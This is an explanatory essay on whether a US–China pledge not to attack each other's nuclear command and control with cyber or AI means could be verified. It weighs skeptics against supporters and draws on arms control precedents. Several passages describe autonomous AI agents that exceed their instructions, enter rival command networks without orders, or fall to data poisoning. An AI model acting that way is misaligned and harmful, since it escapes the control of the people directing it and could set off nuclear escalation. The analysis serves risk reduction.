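# Can a US–China pledge not to attack nuclear command and control with AI or cyber be verified?

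## What the pledge would cover and where the two governments stand

Researchers in the United States and China have proposed that the two governments promise not to use cyber or AI-enabled attacks against each other's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. Both governments say humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither has publicly endorsed the researchers' proposals on NC3.

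The dispute over such a pledge is mostly about verification, which means gathering evidence about whether a party is keeping a commitment and using that evidence to judge compliance. Skeptics think that cyber operations are too hard to observe and to trace to a government, so either side could make the promise without giving anything up or being bound by it. Supporters reply that a public rule of conduct, a hotline or one side's own restraint can reduce danger without inspection. Much depends on exactly what the two sides would promise, and the proposals differ.

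### How an order reaches a weapon

Suppose an early-warning satellite detects the heat of a missile launch. It sends the signal to a ground station, where analysts compare it with radar data to rule out a test or a space launch. A command center passes their assessment to the head of state, who confers with advisers and decides whether to respond. If the leader gives an order, staff encode it and send it over several separate links to missile sites, submarines and bombers. The crews check the code to confirm that the order is genuine, then carry it out.

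US doctrine divides nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) into five functions: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction (Shanahan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Under launch-on-warning, where a state fires before the incoming missiles land, there may be only minutes to complete the whole sequence. The system also has no clear boundary. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many more ordinary military networks and sensors feed into them or could do so. Some satellites, radars and networks are dual-use, meaning they serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Any pledge would have to specify whether it protects these too.

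Losing part of the chain in a crisis is dangerous because of how leaders may react. If the warning sensors fail, leaders cannot tell whether missiles are on the way. If the links to the forces are failing, a leader who already expects war has a reason to fire while the order can still get through. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, writes in the Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that an intruder might cause either loss, by disconnecting the sensors that detect an attack or disabling the commands that trigger a counterattack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, worries about a subtler failure, in which commanders receive false warnings or stop trusting their control over their own forces.

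In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) conclude that cyber operations against NC3 during a nuclear standoff undermine deterrence and make war more likely, partly because the operations depend on secrecy. An attacker who has secretly disabled a rival's weapons cannot reveal this without giving the rival a chance to repair them, so the rival keeps bargaining as though the weapons still worked.

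On numbers, at least, China has more to fear from an attack on NC3 than the United States. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani, writing for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, put China's stockpile at about 600 warheads in October 2025 and the American one at about 3,700. A small arsenal is easier to disable, by cyber means or otherwise, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats*. Jiang (2026) reports in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that some Chinese experts see a partial remedy in their country's policy of never using nuclear weapons first, which they believe makes NC3 simpler and relieves the time pressure on leaders. That remedy works only while leaders trust that enough weapons and communication links would survive a first strike, and an intruder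 in NC3 would damage that trust.

### Access, preparation and effect

A cyber operation against a military network has three stages. The first is access, when the operator enters the network without authorization, which is an intrusion whatever its purpose. The second is preparation, when the operator learns how the network works and puts in place what a later attack would need. US doctrine calls this stage operational preparation of the environment. The third is the effect, which is the attack itself, such as a blinded sensor, a blocked message or a false reading. Spies also need access, so the victim may struggle to tell spying from attack preparation.

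The stages of an attack can be far apart in time. The Arms Control Association points out that an attacker would almost certainly have to penetrate an adversary's missile systems in advance. Most of the work would therefore happen in peacetime, and a pledge that covers only the effect would not restrict it.

AI changes each stage. It can search more systems for weaknesses than a human team could, and do so faster. During preparation, an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision, can choose its next move without waiting for an operator. At the last stage, AI can act too fast for people to intervene. An AI-enabled attack is a cyber operation in which AI finds weaknesses, chooses actions or acts without step-by-step human direction. The possibility that neither government ordered what happened is more serious with such an attack than with older cyber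 operations. Researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warn that, given the mistrust between major powers, a rival could easily mistake an AI-enabled incident for deliberate escalation.

### Three versions of the promise

Under a no-attack pledge, each side would promise not to disrupt, disable or deceive the other's NC3 by cyber means. Under a no-intrusion pledge, each side would also promise not to enter the other's NC3 networks at all, even to spy. A human-decision pledge would require much less, since each side would promise only that no AI system will attack the other's NC3 unless a person has decided on the attack.

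| Pledge | Rules out access? | Rules out preparation? | Rules out the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | No | Only if the text says so | Yes |
| No intrusion | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the attack needs access |
| Human decision | No | No | Only if no person decided on it |

The best-known recent proposals belong mostly in the bottom row. Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, and Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, published them through Brookings in September 2026 as *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and the Tsinghua center have convened since 2019. Reuters summarized the proposals in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (AsiaOne, 2026).

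Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might not be able to tell an accident from an order. Her rule addresses that danger, but it would still allow a deliberate attack on NC3 that a president had personally approved.

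Jiang's September proposal has a similar core. He wanted explicit red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, along with protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", since the two countries could otherwise use the phrase to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. The proposal includes a military hotline for AI incidents. Jiang worries that one side's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other side might read the response as an attack and retaliate.

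Four months earlier, in the May paper, Jiang had come closer to proposing a no-attack pledge. Jiang recommended that Washington and Beijing explore commitments not to attack the AI systems inside each other's NC3, whether by hacking them or by corrupting the data they learn from or rely on (data poisoning). The commitments would apply whether a human or a machine chose the attack. Jiang added that NC3 may be widely distributed and contain many civilian and dual-use parts, and that the two sides should work out how to avoid attacking parts if doing so could cause misunderstandings.

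The weak point of the May proposal is that it would protect AI systems built into NC3, which may not be planned. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3. A month later, Mennesson and Harjani wrote for RSIS that both the United States and China had been exploring doing so and remained opaque about it. If outside experts cannot agree on whether such systems are coming, a promise not to attack them would be hard to apply. A pledge covering all of NC3 would avoid this problem, but not the problem of dual-use systems.

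The broader idea dates back to at least 2014, when Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who then chaired the Center for a New American Security, proposed that the United States, Russia and China agree not to launch cyberattacks on one another's nuclear command and control. A summary of Danzig's report from CNAS (2014) also describes a wider aim of strengthening a "fragile norm" against cyberattacks on each other's vital industries, which the three countries already seemed to observe. The recommendation did not cover AI. In 2021 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Shanghai Institute for International Studies published a joint study of cyber threats to Chinese and American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Jiang says that unofficial US–China talks called for attention to the problem, but that neither government adopted any of their points in its policy.

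### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have concentrated instead on human control over their own weapons. In 2022 the United States said in a UN working paper with Britain and France that it would keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan notes that this paper did not mention AI. He also notes that a draft of the State Department's later declaration on military AI contained similar language, but that the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

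In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political declaration, not a treaty. Mennesson and Harjani at RSIS stress that it is narrow, because it concerns the decision to use the weapons and does not address AI elsewhere in nuclear command, control and communications, such as in the systems that shape what leaders see before they decide.

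The two governments held one round of official talks on AI in May 2024 and agreed to resume them only when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. When Xi came to Washington that September, the two sides agreed to a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The American summary, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), calls the technology "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term. The Chinese summary uses "AI" and adds that it must stay under human control. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares the two texts and notes that the arrangements include no means of enforcement or verification. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which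 are voluntary steps that make a rival's conduct more transparent.

In a speech on November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to use their dialogue to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and would alert each other to serious incidents through it (Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

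Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said in a television interview that they had agreed neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). This is one official's paraphrase, with no definition of "major" or "involved". Nine days later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

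None of this amounts to a promise about the other side's NC3. The United States could keep humans in control of all its launch decisions and still prepare an attack inside a Chinese command network without violating the 2024 statement, and China could do the same to the United States. The Shenzhen understanding comes closer to such a promise. If both governments counted a cyberattack on NC3 as a major military operation, the understanding would resemble Sisson's human-decision pledge. Bessent did not say that they do, and even that reading would permit an attack that a human had ordered.

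Official statements on military AI follow the same pattern. In March 2026 a Chinese defense ministry spokesperson said that all relevant weapon systems must stay under human control (Xinhua, *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications*, 2026). China's November 2025 white paper on arms control is its first to include a chapter on outer space, cyberspace and AI. Jiang reads it as a sign that Beijing will be more active on these subjects, but does not say it commits China to not attacking NC3. Washington might see a drawback in a no-attack pledge. Jiang writes that the United States has for years pursued a "left-of-launch" strategy, which aims to stop enemy missiles before they fire, partly through cyber operations against command systems. If a pledge covered nuclear missiles, the United States would give up part of that option against China.

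### What verification means in a missile treaty

New START, the US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear forces, is an example of a verified commitment. It set numerical limits, including 1,550 deployed warheads for each side. Twice a year, each government declared how many missiles, bombers and warheads it had and where it kept them. The other government checked those declarations using satellites, which could count silos and submarines, and up to 18 on-site inspections a year. It then judged whether the evidence matched the declarations and the limits. In January 2023, the US State Department reported that Russia was not complying because it was refusing inspections.

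The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) cites Russia's war in Ukraine and US concern about China's nuclear buildup as key obstacles to extending it. China was never a party, so the United States and China have no such inspection routine to adapt.

A verified NC3 pledge would need an equivalent for each part of that process: an agreed description of the protected systems, some way for each side to observe what the other does to them, and a standard for deciding that a breach has occurred. Jiang concedes that his measures "fall far short" of credible and verifiable assurances, but recommends them because he thinks doing nothing would be worse.

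## Why skeptics say compliance cannot be checked

Skeptics doubt that anyone could verify a pledge on NC3 the way the United States and Russia verified New START. They draw on work by political scientists and arms control researchers, most of whom describe the obstacles but do not oppose pledges. Some of those who do oppose them think an unverifiable pledge may be worse than none.

In October 2015, the State Department's cyber coordinator, Chris Painter, said that a cyberarms treaty did not make sense and that press reports of Washington and Beijing negotiating an arms control accord for cyberspace were wrong (The Christian Science Monitor's *State Department Cyber Coordinator*).

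### Nothing to count

Satellites can count silos and submarines but cannot see software. If China deleted an attack program in front of American inspectors, an engineer could restore it from a copy the same afternoon. Klare (2019), in *Cyber Battles, Nuclear Outcomes?*, points out that software cannot readily be classified and counted like planes and missiles, and that governments do not agree on what makes a cyberweapon offensive. Klare sees these problems as difficulties for negotiators but still wants the major powers to restrict cyberattacks on NC3.

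According to *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020), states develop nuclear and conventional weapons mostly at home, but much of the work on a cyberattack takes place inside the target's network, and the resulting tools often work only there. Besides code, a pledge would therefore have to limit both access to particular networks and knowledge of how they work, but intelligence officers cannot give up what they have already learned.

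This does mean that the evidence of a breach lies on the victim's own territory. China could search its command networks for American intruders without anyone's permission, but it would have to find intruders who had done all they could to stay hidden.

### Spying or preparation

Suppose China does find American code in one of those networks. Under a pledge that bans preparing an attack as well as launching one, the code is a breach if it is there to enable an attack, but not if it is there to spy. Buchanan and Cunningham conclude that there is no foolproof way to tell which purpose it serves. A burst of traffic between the intruder and the hidden code might point to an attack, but an attack can come without one, and spying can produce the same traffic. The network itself is sometimes a clue. The control system of a power plant, for example, holds little that a spy would want.

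An intrusion into NC3 networks does not by itself show that a state intends to attack them. Acton (2020) explains in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that each nuclear power has a defensive reason to watch the other's forces at all times, which is to spot preparations for a launch. A state with no intention of attacking might therefore want access to the same networks an attacker would choose.

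The purpose of an intrusion can also change. An operator who has been copying files can use the same access to erase them, and the defender may notice nothing until the files are gone. Buchanan and Cunningham cite some evidence that the first blackout caused by hackers in Ukraine, in 2015, began as spying and only later became an attack. Acton adds that even malware that can only spy shows that the network has a vulnerability. Until the defender finds and fixes it, the intruder could use it to send more harmful malware. A promise only to spy would therefore not be believable. Buchanan and Cunningham are concerned with how confusion about an intruder's purpose could turn a crisis into a war; they are not arguing against pledges.

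A no-intrusion pledge would remove the ambiguity, but it would also rule out cyber espionage against NC3. James Van de Velde, a professor at the National Intelligence University who once served on the US team negotiating the START nuclear treaty, objects to that kind of restriction in The Cipher Brief's *Why Cyber Norms are Dumb and Serve Russian Interests*. He expects a norm against cyberattacks to end up restricting American cyber espionage too, which he considers stabilizing because it shows what an adversary can do and sometimes what it intends. He is writing about Russia and civilian infrastructure, but the objection is stronger for NC3, where spying might give warning of a nuclear launch.

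### How much a quiet year proves

An example with invented numbers shows how much detection matters. Suppose American officials think there is a 30% chance that China is breaking a no-intrusion pledge. Assume that China never intrudes if it is keeping the pledge, and that American defenders have a 20% chance of catching it in a given year if it isn't. A year passes and they find nothing.

Suppose China cheats in 30 of 100 such situations and keeps the pledge in the other 70. If the defenders catch 6 of the 30 cheats, they find nothing in 94 situations, and China is cheating in 24 of those. A year in which they find nothing therefore lowers the chance that China is cheating only from 30% to about 26%. If they could catch 90% of cheats, they would find nothing in 73 situations, China would be cheating in only 3 of those, and the chance would fall to about 4%.

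Finding nothing for many years may be weak evidence of compliance, because code hidden well enough to escape the first search may escape the next nine too. Ten years without a detection, at a 20% chance of detection each year, would reduce suspicion about as much as one such year at 90%, but only if each year's chance were independent of the others.

Now suppose that the pledge permits spying, that an honest China spies as often as a cheating China prepares attacks, and that the intrusions all look alike. With the 20% detection rate, the defenders find an intruder in 6 of the 30 cheating cases and 14 of the 70 honest ones. China is cheating in 6 of those 20 cases, so finding an intruder leaves suspicion at 30%, and so does finding nothing. Under these assumptions, better detection would not help, because the defenders would only find more intrusions that they could not interpret.

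The skeptics' conclusion depends partly on which pledge the two sides sign. Under a no-intrusion pledge, either side could make a year without detected intrusions stronger evidence of compliance by improving its own defenses. Gartzke and Lindsay note that data on both NC3 and cyber operations are secret, so outsiders cannot say whether 20% or 90% is closer to the truth.

### Naming the intruder

In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. Officials assumed Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Acton uses the episode to show why attribution is least reliable when leaders most need it: investigators become more accurate with time, which a crisis does not give them. He also notes that China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to penetrate American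 NC3, so the culprit may not be the country that Washington is confronting. IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, advises planners to assume that a non-kinetic attack (one without physical force) cannot be attributed immediately.

Gartzke and Lindsay are less worried about attribution. They expect it to be fairly easy in a nuclear crisis because there would be so few suspects, although they warn that a third party posing as one of the rivals could cause a disastrous mistake. US officials also relied on context in 1998, when they wrongly suspected Iraq of breaking into military computer networks.

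Slow attribution is tolerable for verification, because a government judging compliance in peacetime can take months. Showing the proof to anyone else is harder, so a government could be certain of a breach and still be unable to convince its allies. Van de Velde argues that Washington would often not protest a violation, because a protest could expose the forensic method that had found the code. If it did protest, the accused government could deny everything. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) cites research on the same dilemma in other agreements, where a state that discloses evidence of cheating may lose its ability to detect the next case.

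### What inspectors would see

Inspection is the usual remedy for such doubts, and Coe and Vaynman explain why states so often refuse it. Inspectors must see enough to tell whether a state is cheating, but not so much that its rival gains a military advantage. If no level of access meets both conditions, the states cannot reach a deal.

They find this trade-off between transparency and security in different settings. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. In the 1980s, American negotiators seeking a ban on intermediate-range missiles proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized that the United States could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 INF Treaty succeeded with narrower inspections.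 At one Soviet factory, the Americans could use a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

Coe and Vaynman do not discuss cyber operations, but the trade-off they describe would be severe there. The United States would have to open its cyber operators' records to show that it was not inside Chinese NC3, which would expose their tools and the other networks they had entered. It might also have to share records from its own command networks to prove that China had broken into American NC3, and those records would help the next intruder. A cyber equivalent of the factory sensor would have to confirm that a state was absent from one network without revealing which others it had entered.

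Coe and Vaynman identify conditions that ease the problem. One is a trusted third party that inspects a state and reports only whether it is complying. The precedent is discouraging, since the United States reportedly penetrated the UN inspection body in Iraq. Another is better technology for monitoring from outside, such as the spy satellites that made some Cold War agreements possible. For NC3, this would mean that each state monitors its own networks better, which requires no access to the rival's secrets. States would still have trouble telling spying from preparation for an attack.

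### A capability that works only while secret

Coe and Vaynman also work out when a deal can survive without inspections. Leaving aside a discount for future payoffs, their condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds, and τ is the chance that the rival detects the attempt. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or war, G is the cheater's gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose through exposure, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. If half of attempts succeed and the rival detects 20% of attempts, cheating is exposed 60% of the time.

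That figure is so high because the model assumes that a successful attempt becomes known at once. A newly armed state wants its rival to see its strength because this improves its bargaining position. Gartzke and Lindsay explain why the assumption is reasonable for missiles but not for access to NC3. A nuclear missile remains frightening after the enemy has seen it, and Soviet leaders paraded theirs through Red Square. A cyber operation usually depends on a weakness that the victim does not know about. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but defenders patched against it within weeks of its discovery. A state that had gained access to NC3 would therefore keep quiet, and in the numerical example the chance of exposure would fall from 60% to 20%.

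A state would have just as much trouble proving that it had given up the capability. The United States could show China one route into Chinese networks and promise never to use it again. China would close that route but still not know how many others remained.

Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that a ban on such operations "might seem attractive" but would be hard to monitor and enforce, because the technology depends on deception. They also think the United States would have strong incentives to keep preparing attacks on NC3 in case deterrence failed, even if it benefited from a ban on everyone else. As a precedent, they describe Canopy Wing, an alleged American program to block Soviet military communications just before an attack, known from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained.

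These skeptics acknowledge that their secrecy argument has limits. An intruder with several ways in, or with code that is difficult to remove, could reveal some of its access and remain a threat. They also see value in restraint, and want the president and the secretary of defense to understand and authorize any American operation against NC3.

### Systems with two jobs

Even a perfect detector would be of little use if the two sides disagreed about which systems were off limits. According to Acton, every nuclear-armed state except Britain has delivery systems that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. Schneider (2026) points out in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that dual-use systems are attractive targets in a conventional war.

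If the pledge covered systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, each military would have to give up attacks it might badly want to make in a war over Taiwan. If the pledge did not cover them, a state could disable part of its rival's warning system and say it had complied. A detailed list of protected systems would settle some arguments, but it would also reveal to the rival which systems matter most.

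Acton warns that malware meant for a conventional military network could also spread to a nuclear one by accident, so the victim would see a breach the attacker never intended. He accepts that an agreement would not be verifiable in the traditional sense and that its coverage would be hard to define, but he still thinks a norm is worth pursuing.

### What AI adds

A human-decision pledge would be harder to check than either of the broader ones because it governs a decision made inside the attacker's command. A blinded sensor or a corrupted database can look the same whether a person or an AI system chose the target. An unusually fast operation might suggest automation, but it would not show whether an official had approved the attack beforehand. The best evidence would be in the attacker's logs and orders, which the attacker could alter before sharing them.

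Sisson's concern that a victim could not tell an accidental intrusion from an ordered one applies to verification too. Tracing an intrusion to an American AI agent would not show that Washington had ordered it. If the agent had entered Chinese NC3 without orders, American officials might not know, and their denial would be honest. If they had ordered the intrusion, they could blame a malfunction.

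Perry World House considers some obstacles to agreements on new technology, including the pace of change, "frequently overstated". It argues that militaries absorb AI slowly, so an agreement reached now would for years govern capabilities that are still developing. This is a fair answer to the worry that a pledge would soon be out of date, but it does not help distinguish a malfunction from an ordered attack.

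### Cheap talk and the 1998 precedent

If nobody can check a promise, a state that plans to break it loses little by making it. Jon Lindsay, in a Nautilus Institute essay, calls cyber arms control proposals "inherently incredible" for this reason. Cyber operations rely on deception, so the proposals amount to asking states to promise not to lie, and such a promise is good cover for lying. In the earlier example, an honest China and a cheating China would both sign the pledge, so the signature would leave American suspicion at 30%. Skeptics call such a pledge "cheap talk" because a state gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it.

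Van de Velde thinks a norm would bind the United States, which he calls legalistic, while its adversaries kept placing code in American infrastructure. In his view, the United States would fall behind and might also relax, trusting a promise that its adversaries were breaking. His evidence is mainly that Russia reacted with indifference when Washington accused it of targeting American infrastructure, which is a weak guide to how China would behave.

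The charges that a pledge binds no one and that it puts the United States at a disadvantage are also hard to reconcile. A pledge would put the United States at a disadvantage only if American lawyers and officials took it seriously and Chinese ones did not. Even then, it would not require either country to stop searching its own networks.

The United States and China have already made one nuclear promise that nobody could check. On June 27, 1998, in Beijing, President Jiang Zemin announced that he and Bill Clinton had decided that their countries would "not target the strategic nuclear weapons under their respective control at each other". In the same transcript, published with the Clinton administration's *Remarks Prior to Discussions With President Jiang Zemin of China in Beijing* (1998), Clinton said the step would eliminate any prospect of an accidental launch, show mutual confidence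 and send a helpful signal after India and Pakistan's recent nuclear tests.

Critics called detargeting agreements unverifiable and largely symbolic because crews could retarget the missiles in minutes (Diamond, *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda*). The US–China promise also changed little on the American side. Ten days later, a Pentagon spokesman said that American forces had not been aimed at any country since 1994 and that, as far as he understood, the two governments had not yet worked out any details (Federation of American Scientists, *Mutual Detargeting News*).

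*U.S. Seeks Pact With China on Targeting Missiles* (Erlanger, 1998) reported that China had insisted on combining the targeting promise with a mutual pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, but that the United States had always rejected such pledges, as a matter of doctrine, as essentially meaningless and unverifiable. Washington then accepted the targeting promise even though it was no easier to verify, so lack of verification was evidently not a decisive objection to a promise that required so little.

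The 1998 US–China promise not to target nuclear missiles at each other cannot be checked, but a pledge on nuclear command and control would require each state to give up more. A crew can retarget a missile in minutes, whereas an intruder who has left a well-defended network may need months or years to get back in and prepare an attack. Honoring the pledge would therefore mean giving up real military value, which makes the pledge more useful if both sides keep it but also more tempting to break.

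## The case for a pledge without inspection

Most supporters of a pledge accept that inspectors could not check it, but they dispute the skeptics' conclusion that a promise nobody can check changes nothing. In *Cheap Talk*, the economists Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject both the idea that talk generally leads to good outcomes and the idea that it is never credible. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, talk can be informative if the two sides' interests partly align, but not if one side's gain is always the other's loss. The United States and China are rivals, but both would lose from a nuclear war that neither intended.

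### When a promise can work

In a simple game, each government decides whether to attack the other's NC3 without knowing the other's choice. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second. The numbers are invented.

| | China refrains | China attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **United States refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **United States attacks** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Washington does better by refraining from attacking if it expects Beijing to refrain (a payoff of 3 rather than 2), and by attacking if it expects an attack (1 rather than 0). The same is true for Beijing, so the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. A promise can help even if it does not reveal which governments are honest, as long as it persuades each side that the other will probably refrain. Each then has its own reason to keep the promise.

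If the other side refrains with probability p, refraining is worth 3p on average and attacking is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Refraining is therefore better when p is above one half. A pledge that raised each side's estimate of p from 40% to 60% would lead both to refrain instead of attack.

Even in this game, a government that plans to attack also wants its rival to believe its promise, since it would then get 2 instead of 1. It would make the same promise as an honest government, so the rival needs some other reason to believe it, such as evidence that the government making it also fears a mutual attack.

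If the gain from attacking alone rises to 4, as it might in a war over Taiwan, attacking yields 4 rather than 3 against a rival that refrains, and still 1 rather than 0 against one that attacks. Attacking is then better whatever the other side does, so the promise is worthless. For a smaller gain g, refraining is better only if p is above 1/(4 − g). At a gain of 2.5, each side must be more than two-thirds sure that the other will refrain. At a gain of 3 or more, refraining is not better even if each side is certain that the other will refrain.

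Levite, Lyu and colleagues (2021) draw a similar line between peace and war in *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*, a joint study by the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. They doubt that either country would hold back if its leaders had chosen to fight a large war and were considering using nuclear weapons. Their proposals are mainly meant to prevent a war that neither side wants, and one option would apply only in peacetime.

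### A public rule

A declaratory norm is a publicly stated rule of conduct with no inspection or enforcement. It first affects a government's own forces, because a president who promises not to attack Chinese NC3 has to tell American cyber operators what they may no longer do.

A pledge can also establish who may authorize an attack. Levite and colleagues observe that only top leaders have ever had the authority to order an attack on nuclear weapons or NC3, but that it is unclear whether this applies to cyber operations. They suggest that both governments declare that only top leaders can authorize cyber attacks on these targets. Leaders would also be accountable for what their operators did without express permission. If that rule extended to AI agents, a government could not excuse an attack by blaming a malfunction, although it could still deny that the agent was its own.

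The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) reached a similar position in a dialogue between American and Russian experts. NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) recommends that any cyber operation that could disrupt another country's nuclear deterrent need approval from the same officials who can order the use of nuclear weapons. This rule is more specific than Sisson's and Jiang's proposals, which would keep a human in charge of such an attack but don't specify who.

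A norm can also mark a red line. As an interim step, Levite and colleagues suggest that each government declare that it would treat interference with its NC3 as a grave threat, and acknowledge that the other would view interference with its own NC3 the same way. These declarations wouldn't prohibit anything, so they wouldn't need verification, but neither leader could later claim not to have known how the other would react.

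The closest precedent is the US–Soviet *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* of June 1989. It required each side to take measures to prevent several kinds of incident, including interference with the other's command and control networks. The agreement defines interference as actions that "hamper, interrupt or limit" the systems through which a state controls its forces.

The agreement gave neither side inspectors. Under Article VI, personnel who detected interference could inform the other side's forces. If those forces found they were causing it, they had to stop quickly. A joint military commission would meet at least once a year to consider compliance and other matters.

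The clause is a narrow precedent for NC3. It covers only forces operating near each other in peacetime, and only interference that could injure people or damage equipment. Damage to a satellite does not count, because the definition of equipment excludes spacecraft. Officials from both countries said the pact referred only to unintentional acts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd*. It would not cover an operator who deliberately breaks into a command network from another continent, because the act would be intentional and the operator would not be nearby.

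The complaint procedure is easier to adapt. In one option that Levite and colleagues describe, both sides would take extreme care to avoid the other's core NC3, without listing which systems that includes. A state that found an intruder and attributed it to the other side would say so. The suspect would then have to withdraw at once, unless it could give a reassuring explanation. If it was not responsible, it could help identify who was.

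The victim could then observe whether the intrusion stops. This would be limited evidence, since an intruder that leaves one system may remain in others. A complaint would also reveal to the intruder what the defenders had found, which is one reason Van de Velde expects Washington to stay silent about violations.

The main objection to a norm came from the study's American experts, who found such restraints inadvisable or impractical. They assumed that China would start any conflict, and they did not want to give up ways of limiting its missile strikes. They also doubted that Beijing would comply. The Chinese participants generally welcomed restraint. They said China would not be inclined to launch cyberattacks on American NC3, because they doubted that it could do so as effectively as the United States could attack China's. If they were right about China's abilities in 2021, Washington would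 have given up more than Beijing. Levite and colleagues accept that it would be extremely difficult for each side to verify the other's restraint or prove its own.

### Rules for satellites

A rule about satellites would cover less of NC3 but might be easier to agree on. *NC3 Satellites and Strategic Stability* (Cleobury and Mennesson, 2025), a paper for RSIS, proposes that the United States, Russia and China make a political commitment not to target one another's NC3 satellites. The United States could begin alone, as it did in 2022 when it stopped destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles.

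Cleobury and Mennesson do not expect the commitment to have a verification mechanism, so each state would rely on its own satellites and other sensors. These sensors might detect a missile or an approaching spacecraft, but they would not show that someone had entered a satellite's control software. The three states would also have trouble agreeing on what the commitment covered, since governments do not officially identify many of their NC3 satellites. Beijing might think the commitment favored the United States, which has the most extensive NC3, and would probably want it included in a larger package.

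*Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2021) proposes a rule that the three states could check without inspectors. Each would keep its satellites at least 700 kilometers from any high-altitude satellite another had declared. Satellites changing position could enter this zone after 24 hours' notice, but only one at a time and never closer than 250 kilometers.

Each state would monitor the zones with its own telescopes, radars and space-based sensors. An attacking satellite would need about a day to travel from the edge of a zone to the center on a fuel-efficient path, or six hours if it burned as much fuel as a communications satellite normally uses in a year to hold its position. States would therefore want to check the zones every two or three hours. Acton and colleagues judged that the United States could probably do this already, but were unsure whether Russia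 and China could.

The proposal would protect satellites from a physical approach but not from a cyberattack. Compliance can be checked because a satellite's position is visible from outside, unlike an intruder's presence in a network.

### Notifications and hotlines

Under confidence-building measures, each side agrees to tell the other certain things so that an accident is less likely to look like an attack. Neither side gives up a capability. Lonergan puts the planned US–China AI dialogue and incident channel in this category, and notes that they would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them.

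The United States and the Soviet Union adopted a measure of this kind for warning systems in 1971. Article 3 of their Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War requires each side to notify the other immediately if it sees signs of interference with its missile warning systems or related communications, or if those systems detect unidentified objects, when the event could create a risk of nuclear war.

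Under the agreement, the state that notices a problem must report it, without first having to establish who caused it. The other side then has a chance to explain or deny responsibility before anyone acts. A state could break the rule undetected by saying nothing, but a government that fears it is about to lose its warning system has its own reason to ask the other side about it. The agreement does not forbid interference, and China is not a party to it.

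Notices of missile launches work in a similar way. Acton and colleagues propose that the United States, Russia and China notify one another in advance of space launches and missile tests. They see no need for a verification system, because the notices are meant to reduce the risk that a rival's officers misread a launch their sensors have detected. When they wrote, Russia had notification agreements with both other countries, but the United States and China had none with each other.

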